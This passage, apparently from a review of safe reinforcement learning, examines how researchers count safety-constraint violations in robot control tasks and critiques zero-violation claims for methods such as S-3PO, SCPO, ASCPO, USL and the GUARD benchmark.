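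EMCC accounts for episode length, which is an advantage when episodes can end early. In the Hopper task, an episode stops when the robot falls. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB, a method that penalises the policy increasingly as it nears the limit, but its episodes were also much shorter. Its violations lasted longer relative to episode length, with an EMCC of 0.85 compared with 0.76 for SAC-LB. The budget condition has the same weakness as the episodic cost. At a cost rate of 0.17, a method exceeds a budget of 25 if episodes last 1,000 steps, with an average cost of 170, but meets it if the robot falls after 100 steps, with an average cost of 17.

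Comparisons between types of algorithm need more caution, because EMCC depends on how many episodes a rollout contains. If the six episodes in the example formed two rollouts of three, the maxima would be 0.5 and 0.3, and EMCC for the whole run would rise from 0.23 to 0.40 with no change in the agent's behaviour. In the Circle2D experiments, the on-policy methods, which learn only from data collected by the current policy, gathered ten episodes per rollout, while the off-policy methods, which also reuse older data, gathered one. Each on-policy rollout therefore had more chances to include a long violation.

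Eckel and colleagues report that EMCC fell during training for on-policy methods but showed no clear trend for off-policy ones. Their tables show a weaker contrast, with EMCC falling from the first third of training to the last in 11 of 14 on-policy cases and 16 of 21 off-policy cases. However, some of the largest increases were in off-policy cases, such as SAC-Lagrangian's rise from 0.61 to 0.97 on the Hopper task.

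### What excess and recovery times add

Measures of excess show how a method behaves around its budget, but they can't support a claim of zero unsafe steps. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on eight tasks, with ten seeds each. P3O, which increases its penalty on cost when the policy goes over budget, learned fastest on average and had the highest cumulative violation on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid must stay below a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the budget.

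PPO-PID adjusts the Lagrangian penalty with a controller that also reacts to how quickly the cost is changing. Its cumulative violation was lower than the ordinary Lagrangian method's on every task where either method went over budget. The two methods looked similar at the end of training, so a table of final results would not have shown the difference.

The humanoid speed task shows the same problem more clearly. All four methods ended within the budget, but only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout training. FOCOPS also barely learned the task, and its robot was unlikely to exceed the speed limit because it hardly moved.

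On two other tasks, every method had a cumulative violation of zero. Even ordinary PPO ended within the budget on both, so these zeros are weak evidence that the safety methods prevented violations. A training result of zero needs an unconstrained baseline to show that violations were possible on the task.

Cumulative violation also departs from Ray and colleagues' original advice to count all of the agent's experience, because it uses the policy's cost as evaluated at points during training. It may therefore miss a short burst of unsafe exploration between two evaluations.

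Belouadah and colleagues designed their measures to test whether CSPO recovers quickly after exceeding the cost budget. CSPO is a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that applies only during a violation and is gentler where a small change to the policy would change the cost a lot. On the Point goal task, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return to the budget and had 66.4 violations, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 epochs and had 111.6 violations. The violation figures must count epochs rather than separate violations, because 111.6 violations lasting 7.1 epochs each would not fit into a run of 500 epochs.

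A recovery time of 3.1 epochs amounts to about 62,000 steps. APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian one, recovered sooner than CSPO on the Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah tasks.

Recovery time and the number of epochs over budget also measure different things. On a task in which the Point robot presses buttons, CSPO recovered in 3.7 epochs and PPO-Lagrangian in 5.1, but CSPO spent 104.0 epochs over budget and PPO-Lagrangian only 82.6. A reader needs both numbers to tell whether a method went over budget often and briefly or seldom and for a long time.

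### Steps that may go uncounted

A total count of violations is complete only if it covers all of the agent's interaction with its environment. An agent may interact with its environment before training officially starts, and violations in that phase are easy to leave out.

Some algorithms begin with random actions to fill their memory with varied data. In the experiments by Eckel and colleagues, the off-policy methods took 50,000 random steps at the start of each 10-million-step run on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. If half of those steps were unsafe, they would add 25,000 violations but only 0.0025 to the cost rate. The definition of cost rate covers all interaction during training, so it should include these steps, which a count starting at the first policy update would miss.

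Pretraining raises the same question on a larger scale. In one experiment with CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy with ordinary PPO for half of the training steps, then continued training it with a safe method for the other half. Counting violations only for the safe method would leave out those from the first half, when nothing discouraged unsafe behaviour. Similarly, an agent that learns from an existing dataset may have taken no unsafe steps itself, but whoever collected the data may have recorded many. The dataset has to contain some unsafe examples for the agent to learn from it what unsafe behaviour looks like.

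Readers of GUARD can partly check what its violation count includes. Two of its methods, TRPO-SL and TRPO-USL, use a learned safety filter. To train the filters, Zhao and colleagues ran ordinary, unconstrained TRPO for the first third of training, or about 2 million steps of a standard 6-million-step run. The safe methods had a target cost of zero, but the warm-up did not optimize for it.

Zhao and colleagues define cost rate as the average cost over the entire training run, which implies that the warm-up counts. Their results for a three-jointed robot arm allow a rough test. TRPO alone had a cost rate of 0.0293. TRPO-SL finished with an episodic cost of 0.48, or about 0.0005 per step in episodes of 1,000 steps. If its cost rate left out the warm-up and the filter worked equally well throughout, the rate would be about 0.0005. If it included the warm-up, the estimate would be

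$$\tfrac13(0.0293)+\tfrac23(0.0005)\approx 0.0101.$$

The reported value is 0.0115. TRPO-USL finished with an episodic cost of 8.68. For it, the same calculation gives 0.0087 without the warm-up and 0.0156 with it, and the reported value is 0.0163.

Both results are consistent with a cost rate that includes the warm-up, but they don't prove it, because a filter that performed badly at first and improved later could also raise the average. For TRPO-SL, however, that explanation would require an average episodic cost of 11.5 after the warm-up, about 24 times the final value. On tasks where the filter made little difference, such as steering the two-legged Walker to a goal, the cost rate would be almost the same with or without the warm-up, so these tasks can't show whether it was included.

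If the warm-up counts, these methods could not have achieved zero violations during training on the arm task, however good their filters were. At TRPO's average rate, 2 million unconstrained steps add a cost of about 59,000 before the filter is switched on. Reporting separate totals for the warm-up and the filtered phase would show both the total cost accumulated during training and how well the filter performs.

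Simulator look-ahead also adds uncounted steps. Some filters, including the implicit safe set algorithm, test candidate actions in a simulator before the agent acts. If a candidate leads to a collision, the software discards it, restores the earlier state and tries another. The collision is not counted as a violation because the agent did not take that action in the official run.

Excluding violations in discarded simulations is reasonable if the aim is to count harm, since those simulations damage nothing. But the number of official steps understates how much simulated experience the method used. With ten candidate actions per step, a run of 10 million steps involves another 100 million simulated transitions. The resulting count of zero violations also depends on an accurate simulator, because a physical robot can't undo a collision and try a different action.

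## Counting violations after training

To test a finished policy, researchers stop updating it, run it for a number of episodes and count the unsafe ones. They first have to make several choices about the test, each of which can turn a nonzero count into zero without making the policy safer.

### Which checkpoint to test

Training software periodically saves copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and a paper usually reports results for one of them. The choice matters because the cost can change a lot between checkpoints. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained agents on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track. One of their PPO-Lagrangian baselines had an average episodic cost of 20.9 in the final epoch, within the budget of 25, but averaged 41.4 over the last ten epochs.

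Picking the checkpoint with the fewest violations biases the reported count downward if researchers report the same episodes they used to pick it. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each unsafe in 30% of episodes, and researchers test each one on ten episodes. A given checkpoint has less than a 3% chance of passing all ten, but there is about a 44% chance that at least one of the 20 will. Reporting that checkpoint's ten episodes would give a count of zero for a policy that is unsafe in 30% of episodes. Running new episodes after the selection removes this bias.

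A saved file may also contain the wrong policy. One of Tetteh and Fleming's runs saved only its initial, untrained policy, which had an average cost of 307.9. The two trained policies from the same method averaged 27.5 and 15.8. Including the untrained one would have raised the method's average from 21.6 to 117.1, so they left it out. On a task where an untrained robot hardly moves, the same mistake could lower the count instead.

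### Random or deterministic actions

Many algorithms learn a stochastic policy. For each state, the network outputs an average action and a spread, and the agent draws its action at random from the distribution they define. This randomness helps the agent explore during training. In tests, researchers often have the agent take the average action instead.

Suppose the average action takes a robot past a hazard with 5 centimetres to spare, and the noise shifts its path sideways with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. The robot then enters the hazard on about 5% of passes with the noise on and never with it off.

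A deterministic test is appropriate if the deployed robot will also run without noise. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that real applications often demand deterministic policies for reliability, safety and traceability. But switching off the noise produces a different policy, which may break a constraint that the noisy one satisfied. For example, a robot may have learned to steer left when a pillar is slightly to its right, and right when it is slightly to its left. If the robot starts out heading straight for the pillar, noise soon pushes it off centre and it steers around the pillar, but without noise it may drive straight into it.

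A policy trained with noise needs a separate guarantee once the noise is removed. Montenegro and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to the best deterministic policy that satisfies the constraints, even though it trains with noise and removes it only at the end. The proof depends on assumptions about the noise and the shape of the optimisation problem. The constraints limit expected cost, so the guarantee does not rule out individual unsafe steps.

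Switching off the noise does not always lower the cost. Tetteh and Fleming compared PPO-Lagrangian with a version that adds a reward from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence. They trained three policies per method for two million steps on a driving task in Bullet Safety-Gym, another set of simulated environments. In the last epoch of training, with random actions, the average cost was 43.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 25.6 for the CLIP version. In deterministic tests, PPO-Lagrangian's cost fell to 34.2 and the CLIP version's rose to 32.3, which removed most of the difference between them.

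### Filter on or off

A policy can give opposite results depending on whether its safety filter is on. Yun and colleagues showed this with a simulated drone that had to fly a vertical loop without rising above 3 metres. The top of the loop was at 3.5 metres, so following it perfectly would break the constraint.

One trained policy first ran for 1,000 episodes with its built-in filter, and all were safe. With the filter disabled, the same policy made the drone cross the ceiling in every episode. The drone's highest point averaged 0.49 metres above the limit, almost exactly as far as the loop itself extends above it. The network had evidently learned to fly the loop and rely on the filter to keep the drone below the ceiling.

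Yun and colleagues also did the reverse, adding the filter only for the test to a policy trained to fly the loop with no safety mechanism. All 1,000 episodes were again safe, so the filter alone was enough for safety. Training through the filter improved performance, with tracking errors 41–45% lower.

If engineers will deploy the whole system, the relevant violation count is the one with the filter on. Counting with the filter off shows what could happen if it failed or someone removed it.

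### Where episodes start

Some starting states make a violation unavoidable, so researchers may exclude them from a test. For the filter of Yun and colleagues, the criterion depends on a backup policy, a second controller that tries to steer the system into a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. The filter admits only actions that keep this escape route open. A starting state $x$ is accepted if it belongs to the set

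$$\mathcal{C}_T=\{x:\ \Phi(x,t)\in\mathcal{S}\ \text{for all } t\in[0,T],\ \text{and}\ \Phi(x,T)\in\mathcal{B}\}.$$

Here $\Phi(x,t)$ is the state after the backup policy has run for time $t$, $\mathcal{S}$ is the safe set, $\mathcal{B}$ is the small region, and $T$ is the time allowed.

The safety theorem requires starts from which the backup policy can recover within its time limit, and every method in the comparison used the same screening. Along with hopeless starts, the screening rejects states from which another manoeuvre would work, or from which the backup policy would succeed with more time. In a lane-keeping task, the backup policy had one second and could recover from about 33% of the states in the region it was designed for. Since a zero count covers only accepted starts, a paper should also report how many candidate starts were rejected.

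The accepted starts may also be very similar. In the drone task, Yun and colleagues moved the starting position by at most 10 centimetres in each direction from a single point. The simulated physics and the actions used in testing were deterministic, so the starting state determined the rest of each episode, and the 1,000 episodes were slight variations of one flight.

### When an episode ends

Ending an episode at its first violation does not change the number of unsafe episodes, but ending it earlier for another reason can lower that number. For example, if a walking robot falls over at step 200 and the episode ends, it cannot exceed its speed limit at step 600.

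A short time limit has the same effect. Suppose a policy has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a violation at each step, given that the episode has been safe so far. About 1% of 106-step episodes will then be unsafe, compared with about 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes.

Each drone episode lasted 106 steps, or about 2.1 seconds, which is enough for one loop. Ten thousand episodes add up to almost six hours of simulated flight, but they don't test whether the drone would violate the constraints on a second loop. The theorem covers flights of any length if its assumptions hold.

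### How many episodes

If a policy is unsafe in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of seeing no unsafe episode in $n$ independent ones is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 100 episodes is unsafe, the true rate of unsafe episodes could still be as high as 3%. With no unsafe episodes in 1,000, this limit falls to 0.3%, and with none in 10,000, it falls to 0.03%.

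The formula works only if $n$ counts independent trials. Steps within an episode are not independent, because each state is nearly the same as the one before. Driving a car along an empty road for 1,000 steps tests its behaviour there once, not 1,000 times. A million safe steps from 1,000 episodes therefore support a limit of 0.3% on the chance of a violation per episode, but not a limit of three unsafe steps in a million. If both the policy and the simulator are deterministic, repeating an episode from the same start adds no evidence.

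### How many trained policies

Episodes can be independent trials of one trained policy without being independent trials of the method that produced it. Training again with a different seed gives a different policy, which may fail often even if the first never did. To put an upper bound on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy, $n$ must be the number of runs. If none of ten runs produces an unsafe policy, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, however many episodes each policy completed.

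Tetteh and Fleming measured how much training runs can differ by training two sets of agents with the same settings in the hardest configuration of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. For each policy, they measured the share of 50 test episodes with a cost above 100, four times the budget. Four training seeds appeared in both sets, and the average rate for these seeds differed by 11.5 percentage points between the sets. If each set's 200 episodes from these seeds had been independent trials of the method, the standard error of the difference would have been only about 4 points. Most of the gap probably came from differences in training, which reusing the seeds did not prevent.

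They therefore estimated uncertainty by resampling whole training runs instead of single episodes. This works for nonzero rates, but if every run has zero violations, every resample does too, and the interval goes from zero to zero, even with only three runs. The $3/n$ rule or its exact form still gives a useful upper limit in this case.

### Ten policies and 10,000 episodes

Yun and colleagues' main experiment avoids several of these problems. They compared eight methods on the drone task and the lane-keeping task. In the lane-keeping task, a vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 metres to either side but must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre. They trained each method with ten seeds and chose one checkpoint per seed using ten-episode evaluations. They then tested each chosen checkpoint on 1,000 episodes, for a total of 10,000 per method. An episode counted as safe only if every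 state satisfied every constraint.

| Method | Filter in test | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: largest sideways violation | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | No | 1.8% | 8.12 m | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| SAC, high penalty | No | 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | No | 30.0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | No | 64.2% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
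| CBF-RL | Yes | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| MPS | Yes | 97.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 0 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Yes | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Yes | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Yun and colleagues' method, PS2-RL, had the lowest position error of the completely safe methods on each task when it used the learned backup policy, so it did not achieve zero violations by avoiding the task. Each of its ten policies had 1,000 safe episodes, which puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on each policy's failure rate. The upper bound on their average failure rate is 0.03% if all 10,000 episodes are independent.

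In a further drone experiment with two side walls, PS2-RL was again safe in every episode, but all ten policies started from the same 1,000 states. The ten runs repeated only the second stage of training, so the policies also shared one backup policy, and a weakness in it could have affected all ten.

A method can record zero violations in testing without a safety guarantee. The high-penalty version of SAC, a standard algorithm, has no filter and loses 1,000 units of reward for each unsafe step. Like PS2-RL, it had no violations on the lane task. On the drone task, its worst policy was unsafe in 2 of 1,000 episodes, by at most 4 millimetres. In a test of only 100 episodes, that policy would have had about an 82% chance of recording no violations.

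The interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the seeds, was still 100% for this method on the drone task. The total over all episodes and the worst seed's result are more informative for a zero-violation claim. The largest violation also gives a basic measure of severity. CPO kept the vehicle safe in almost two-thirds of lane episodes, but in the worst one it ended up 76.94 metres beyond the limit.

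A filter does not guarantee zero violations either. MPS switches to a recovery policy if the proposed action would leave that policy unable to bring the vehicle back to safety. Some of its lane episodes were still unsafe, which Yun and colleagues attribute to rapid switching near the boundary.

The PS2-RL theorem assumes that the filter enforces its constraints exactly, but the code checks them at a limited number of moments along the backup policy's path and solves the resulting equations only to a set tolerance. The test complements the theorem by checking the software. In the test, these approximations led to no recorded violations.

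### Defects in the evaluation software

Even a careful protocol can fail if the software doesn't run the test that researchers intended. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) documents four defects in an evaluation pipeline built from Safety-Gymnasium, OmniSafe and MetaDrive.

The first flaw biases absolute violation rates. The tests on new roads were meant to use MetaDrive scenarios numbered from 10,000 upward. But the software divided each number by the size of the training pool, also 10,000, and used the remainder. Scenario 10,007 became scenario 7, and the two runs were identical to the last bit. All the test scenarios therefore came from the training pool. There is no record of which ones each agent saw in training, so the overlap is unknown.

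Violation rates measured this way probably underestimate the rates on unfamiliar roads, and a zero would support a claim only about the training pool. Tetteh and Fleming still consider the differences between methods valid, because the defect affected all of them in the same way. This is reasonable if every method benefits equally from familiar roads, but a method that memorises more of its training scenarios would have an advantage.

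The second defect is that MetaDrive generated new traffic at every reset, even when the scenario number stayed the same. Two runs of one policy in one scenario differed at all 1,000 steps. This breaks paired comparisons, in which two methods are supposed to face identical situations, but it does not bias the average rate, since each run still draws from the same range of conditions. Keeping the traffic the same across resets made the runs identical, but it meant testing only one traffic pattern per scenario.

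The third defect prevents exact replay on other machines. Five replays on the group of computers that produced the original runs matched them exactly, while none of seven replays on other groups did. The defect is not known to systematically raise or lower violation rates, but another laboratory that reruns a zero-violation test may get different episodes even with the same policy and seeds.

Tetteh and Fleming describe a related problem with Bullet Safety-Gym in their earlier paper. Reusing an evaluation seed does not reproduce the same starting state. Two methods tested with matching seeds face different starts, so a statistical test that treats their episodes as pairs would be wrong. The rates are still usable as averages over random starts, so Tetteh and Fleming ran 200 episodes per policy to reduce the sampling error.

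They also found that a MetaDrive simulator reused for several episodes keeps some of its state, so one episode can affect the next. This breaks the independence that the $3/n$ rule requires and could shift a measured violation rate in either direction. Their final protocol creates a new simulator for every episode.

The last of the four defects can make an inactive policy look successful, though it doesn't change violation counts. The software added the CLIP bonus to the logged return, and in nine FormulaOne runs the bonus made up more than 99% of the total. None of the policies tested for progress had completed even one of the track's seven stages, but a reader could have concluded from the high return that the car was driving well.

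The return without the bonus reveals a policy that stays safe by doing almost nothing. One CPO policy on this track barely moved, so it had a total cost of 2 over 20 episodes and a slightly negative return. Tetteh and Fleming count an episode as a violation only if its cost exceeds 25, so this policy's violation rate was 0%, even though it did not avoid every unsafe step.

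## What methods that claim zero violations have reported

Several research groups have aimed for zero violations from a robot that still does its task, but their published results are not equally strong evidence of zero violations. Some groups report exact counts of zero, and some report averages that round to 0.0000. Others report a small positive number and call it near-zero, or plot a curve that runs along the bottom of a graph.

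### A filter that queries a simulator

The implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA) is a safety filter for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. It needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any state and action. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) describe the algorithm in *Learn With Imagination* and build their own method on it.

An engineer first chooses a function $\phi_0$ of the state that is positive when the state is unsafe. To avoid collisions, this can be $\phi_0=d_{\min}-d$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle and $d_{\min}$ is the required clearance. Distance alone does not show whether a fast robot can still stop, so ISSA uses a safety index $\phi$ that also includes how quickly $\phi_0$ is changing. In state $s$, the filter admits an action $a$ only if

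$$\phi(f(s,a))\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\;0\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state according to the simulator and $\eta$ is a small positive number. If the index is now −0.2, it may rise to 0 but no higher. If it is 0.3 and $\eta$ is 0.05, it must fall to 0.25 or less, so the robot has to move back toward safety. When the policy proposes an action that fails this test, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes.

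The proof that an admissible action always exists requires a mobile robot avoiding obstacles on a flat floor, with controls that can produce any acceleration and turning rate within known limits. It also requires that the time step approach zero and that at most one obstacle be critical at any moment. Sun and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are deterministic and that the simulator matches the system exactly.

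The experiments combined ISSA with TRPO, which has no safety constraint, on nine tasks in which a robot travels to a goal. Each run lasted 6 million steps, or 7.5 million for the two-legged Walker, and the results are averages over two seeds. Touching a pillar added 1 per step to the safety cost. Entering a hazard added the distance from the robot to the hazard's edge, so a shallow crossing added very little.

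With the filter on, the average episodic cost in the last epoch was 0.0000 on only two of the nine tasks. The cost was higher where the proof's assumptions were less likely to hold. For the simple Point robot, it rose from 0.0020 with one pillar to 0.0427 with four and 0.0709 with eight, and more pillars make it more likely that two are critical at once. The four-legged Ant, which is far from a simple mobile platform, had a cost of 0.3516 with the filter and 0.3559 without it.

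### S-3PO: a filter in training and none in the test

A filter that blocks every unsafe action also keeps the policy from learning why those actions are unsafe. Sun and colleagues designed S-3PO to solve this problem. It keeps ISSA on during training and charges the policy an "imaginary cost" for each correction:

$$\Delta\phi_t=\phi(f(s_t,a_t))-\phi(f(s_t,a_t^*)).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action the policy proposed and $a_t^*$ is the filter's replacement. The simulator computes the state each action would lead to, and the imaginary cost is the difference in the safety index between those two states. If the proposed action would raise the index to 0.4 and the replacement would bring it to 0, the imaginary cost is 0.4.

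Other researchers have applied a fixed penalty per correction, or one that grows with the distance between the original and corrected actions. This distance can be misleading because a slight change in steering may determine whether there is a collision. On a task with four hazards, Sun and colleagues obtained a lower cost rate with the imaginary cost than with a penalty based on the size of the correction.

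S-3PO limits the expected value of the highest imaginary cost in an episode to zero. At the end of every epoch, Sun and colleagues also ran the policy for 10,000 steps with the filter off. Their results from the last epoch, together with the cost rate over the whole of training, were:

| Task | Cost, filter on | Cost rate in training | Cost, filter off | Steps with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
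| Point, 1 hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 2.9% |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.2% |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.1710 | 3.4% |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.6% |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0114 | 1.2% |
| Point, 8 pillars | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0147 | 2.3% |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0313 | 3.8% |
| Ant, 1 hazard | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.01% |
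| Walker, 1 hazard | 0.2665 | 0.0025 | 0.3437 | 3.2% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that S-3PO achieves zero violations during training. Both training measures are zero to four decimal places on five of the nine tasks, and all five use the Point robot. With eight pillars, the cost in the last epoch was zero, but a cost rate of 0.0002 over 6 million steps amounts to about 1,200 steps of contact per run. S-3PO clearly failed on the Walker, where its final cost with the filter on was higher than the 0.2395 of TRPO with no filter, although its cost rate over the whole run was about a third of TRPO's.

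The zeros are also stronger evidence in the pillar tasks than in the hazard tasks. Each step of contact with a pillar adds 1 to the cost, and an epoch of 30,000 steps has so few episodes that even one contact would still show after rounding. The final-epoch zeros for pillars are therefore exact. A hazard cost can be arbitrarily small, so the hazard zeros may be rounded. If distances are in metres, an agent could spend 25,000 steps of a full run one centimetre inside a hazard, and the cost rate would still round to 0.0000.

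With the filter off, the cost was zero on four tasks, but the evidence is modest. An episode in these tasks probably ends when the robot reaches the goal, and TRPO's results suggest that a typical Point episode lasts about 70 steps. The unfiltered test would then contain roughly 140 episodes per policy. By the $3/n$ rule, zero violations in 140 episodes is still consistent with up to about 2% of episodes being unsafe.

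Sun and colleagues also list a cost rate for the unfiltered tests, but it equals the filtered training rate to four decimal places on every task, even where the episodic costs differ widely. The training figures most likely appear twice, so the episodic cost is the only usable measure of the policy without its filter.

### Guarantees in expectation

S-3PO takes its method of enforcing a constraint from State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO), which has no filter and needs no simulator to query. Trust-region theory deals with sums, so Zhao and colleagues had to rewrite SCPO's limit on the highest cost in an episode as a limit on a sum. They add the highest cost so far, $M_t$, to the state and define a new cost that counts only increases in it:

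$$D_t=\max\{C_t-M_t,\;0\}.$$

If the costs in an episode are 0, 0.1, 0.05, 0.3 and 0.2, the increases in the highest cost so far are 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0. They add up to 0.3, the highest cost in the episode.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if each update solves their optimisation problem, the expected highest cost of the new policy stays within the limit $w$. To be sure of this, the update has to leave a margin of

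$$2(H+1)\,\epsilon\sqrt{\delta/2},$$

where $H$ is the episode length, $\delta$ is the largest allowed change to the policy, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the new policy's actions could change the expected cost from a single state. With the settings in their experiments, $H=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.02$, the margin is about 200 times $\epsilon$.

They acknowledge as a limitation that the guarantee holds only in expectation, so violations can still occur in deployment. But their experiments set the limit to zero, and a policy that truly met that limit would have no violations.

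The learned policies did not satisfy the constraint. The software estimates costs from samples and solves only an approximation of the problem. When it finds no update that satisfies the constraint, it accepts one that does not raise the estimated cost.

On 14 tasks, with two seeds each, SCPO's final episodic cost ranged from 0.0040 to 0.2589. The lowest figure, for the Point robot with one pillar, amounts to one step of contact in 250 episodes, and the highest, with eight pillars, amounts to one step in about four episodes. SCPO had the lowest cost of nine methods on 12 of the tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe these results as near-zero and strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor before using SCPO where safety is critical.

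Short episodes contribute to the low costs per episode. In these experiments, the environment resets as soon as the robot reaches its goal. In GUARD's version of the task, a new goal appears and the episode continues. For the Point robot with eight hazards, TRPO's episodic cost was 0.54 in the SCPO experiments and 7.46 in GUARD. Its cost rates were almost the same, at 0.0071 and 0.0067. SCPO's final cost on this task was 0.14 per episode, which would be nearly 2 per 1,000 steps if episodes lasted about 75 steps.

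The results also vary between experiments. On the Swimmer task with one hazard, SCPO had a final cost of 0.0743 in its original paper. When Sun and colleagues ran it on what appears to be the same task, its final cost was 0.3919, slightly higher than TRPO's 0.3840. Both SCPO figures are averages of only two seeds, so neither is a reliable estimate of a new run's cost.

### Guarantees with high probability

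Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that SCPO ignores the variance of the highest cost, so violations may still happen at a significant rate if the distribution has a long tail. Their method, ASCPO, limits a combination of the two:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)+k\,\mathcal{V}(\pi)\le w.$$

$\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{V}$ are the mean and variance of the highest cost in an episode under policy $\pi$, and $k$ sets the strictness.

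Suppose one policy has a highest cost of 0.01 in every episode, while another has a highest cost of 1 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest. The mean highest cost is 0.01 for both, so they are equivalent under SCPO. The variances are 0 and 0.0099. With $k=10$, ASCPO's measure is 0.01 for the first policy and 0.109 for the second.

The theorem states that the highest cost stays below $\mathcal{E}+k\mathcal{V}$ with probability at least

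$$1-\frac{1}{k^2\psi+1},$$

where $\psi$ is the smallest value that the variance can take. The formula follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. For $\psi=0.0099$, setting $k=10$ gives a probability of only about 50%, and reaching 99% requires $k=100$. The bound is then 1.0 for the second policy in the example, so the theorem guarantees only that its highest cost stays at or below 1 in 99% of episodes.

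The theorem is least useful for policies with zero violations. It requires $\psi$ to be positive, but a policy that never violates the constraint has a highest cost of 0 in every episode and therefore a variance of 0. If such a policy is available, $\psi$ is 0 and so is the guaranteed probability. The bound still holds for that policy, because its mean and highest cost are equal, but the guaranteed probability does not reflect this. ASCPO offers a way to control long tails without knowledge of the dynamics, but its theorem does not prove zero violations.

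### Zero cost after convergence

In *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues aim for zero cost in the finished policy and explicitly do not try to prevent violations during training. They introduce a method, Unrolling Safety Layer (USL), and a toolkit, SafeRL-Kit, with five safe algorithms and six tasks. In the tasks, an Ant runs under a speed limit, a cart balances a pole, a quadrotor follows a circle, a Point robot avoids hazards, a robot arm pushes a cube past another cube, and a car drives in traffic. Every task returns a cost of 1 or 0.

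USL learns an estimate $Q_c(s,a)$ of the discounted total of future costs after action $a$ in state $s$. The constraint is $Q_c(s,a)\le\delta$ at every state the agent visits. First, a policy network trained with a penalty on excess cost proposes an action. A correction layer then lowers the estimated cost in small steps:

$$a_{k+1}=a_k-\frac{\eta}{Z_k}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a_k}\max\{Q_c(s,a_k)-\delta,\;0\}.$$

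The factor $Z_k$ scales the gradient so that no part of the action changes by more than $\eta$ in one step. Zhang and colleagues use $\eta=0.05$ and at most 20 steps, so each part can change by at most 1 in total. If 1 means full throttle and −1 means full braking, the layer can take a car from full throttle to neutral but not to braking. Zhang and colleagues rely on the network to propose an action close to a safe one.

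The threshold also leaves room for violations. Zhang and colleagues set $\delta=0.1$ on all six tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy with one unsafe step in every thousand, spread evenly, has

$$Q_c=\frac{0.001}{1-0.99}=0.1,$$

which meets the constraint. They prove that if $\delta\le\epsilon\gamma^T$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the expected cost of a step stays within $\epsilon$ over the next $T$ steps. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $T=100$, however, a threshold of 0.1 guarantees only an $\epsilon$ of about 0.27.

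Their learning curves cover 100,000 to 1 million steps, depending on the task, with a dashed line at zero cost. The vertical axis for the speed-limit task runs from 0% to 100% of steps, so a policy that breaks the limit on one step in 200 looks the same as one that never breaks it. The curves can show that USL's cost falls faster or further than another method's, but supporting a claim of zero violations requires a count of the violations.

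### GUARD as a common test

GUARD lets researchers compare many methods under the same conditions. Its 72 task suites combine four tasks, nine robots and two kinds of constraint. The tasks are reaching a goal, pushing a ball, chasing moving targets and defending an area against them. Zhao and colleagues report results for 45 of the suites, 36 with eight fixed hazards and nine with eight ghosts.

They tested TRPO and seven safe methods that build on it. TRPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-FAC and TRPO-IPO add a penalty or barrier to the objective. CPO and PCPO constrain each update. TRPO-SL and TRPO-USL correct individual actions with a learned filter. All seven safe methods had a target cost of zero and used networks of the same size. Runs lasted 6 million steps, or 30 million for the more complex robots, with two seeds per suite.

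Only one of the 315 final costs for the safe methods is 0.0000, which TRPO-SL achieved on the task in which a drone defends an area. This is weak evidence for the filter, because TRPO without it had a cost of only 0.0771 on that task, and TRPO-SL had the lowest reward of all eight algorithms. TRPO-SL also violated constraints during training, with a cost rate of 0.0001. On 34 of the 45 suites, even the best safe method had a final cost above 1 per episode.

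Zhao and colleagues rank the filter methods inconsistently. In their overview of the results, they write that the filter methods reduce cost better than the others. But later they rank the Lagrangian group first on safety, the CPO group second and the filter methods last.

The later ranking uses costs divided by TRPO's cost on the same suite, so that 1 means no improvement over an unconstrained policy. Applying this to the task of reaching goals among eight hazards gives the following values:

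| Robot | TRPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | TRPO-SL | TRPO-USL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 7.46 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
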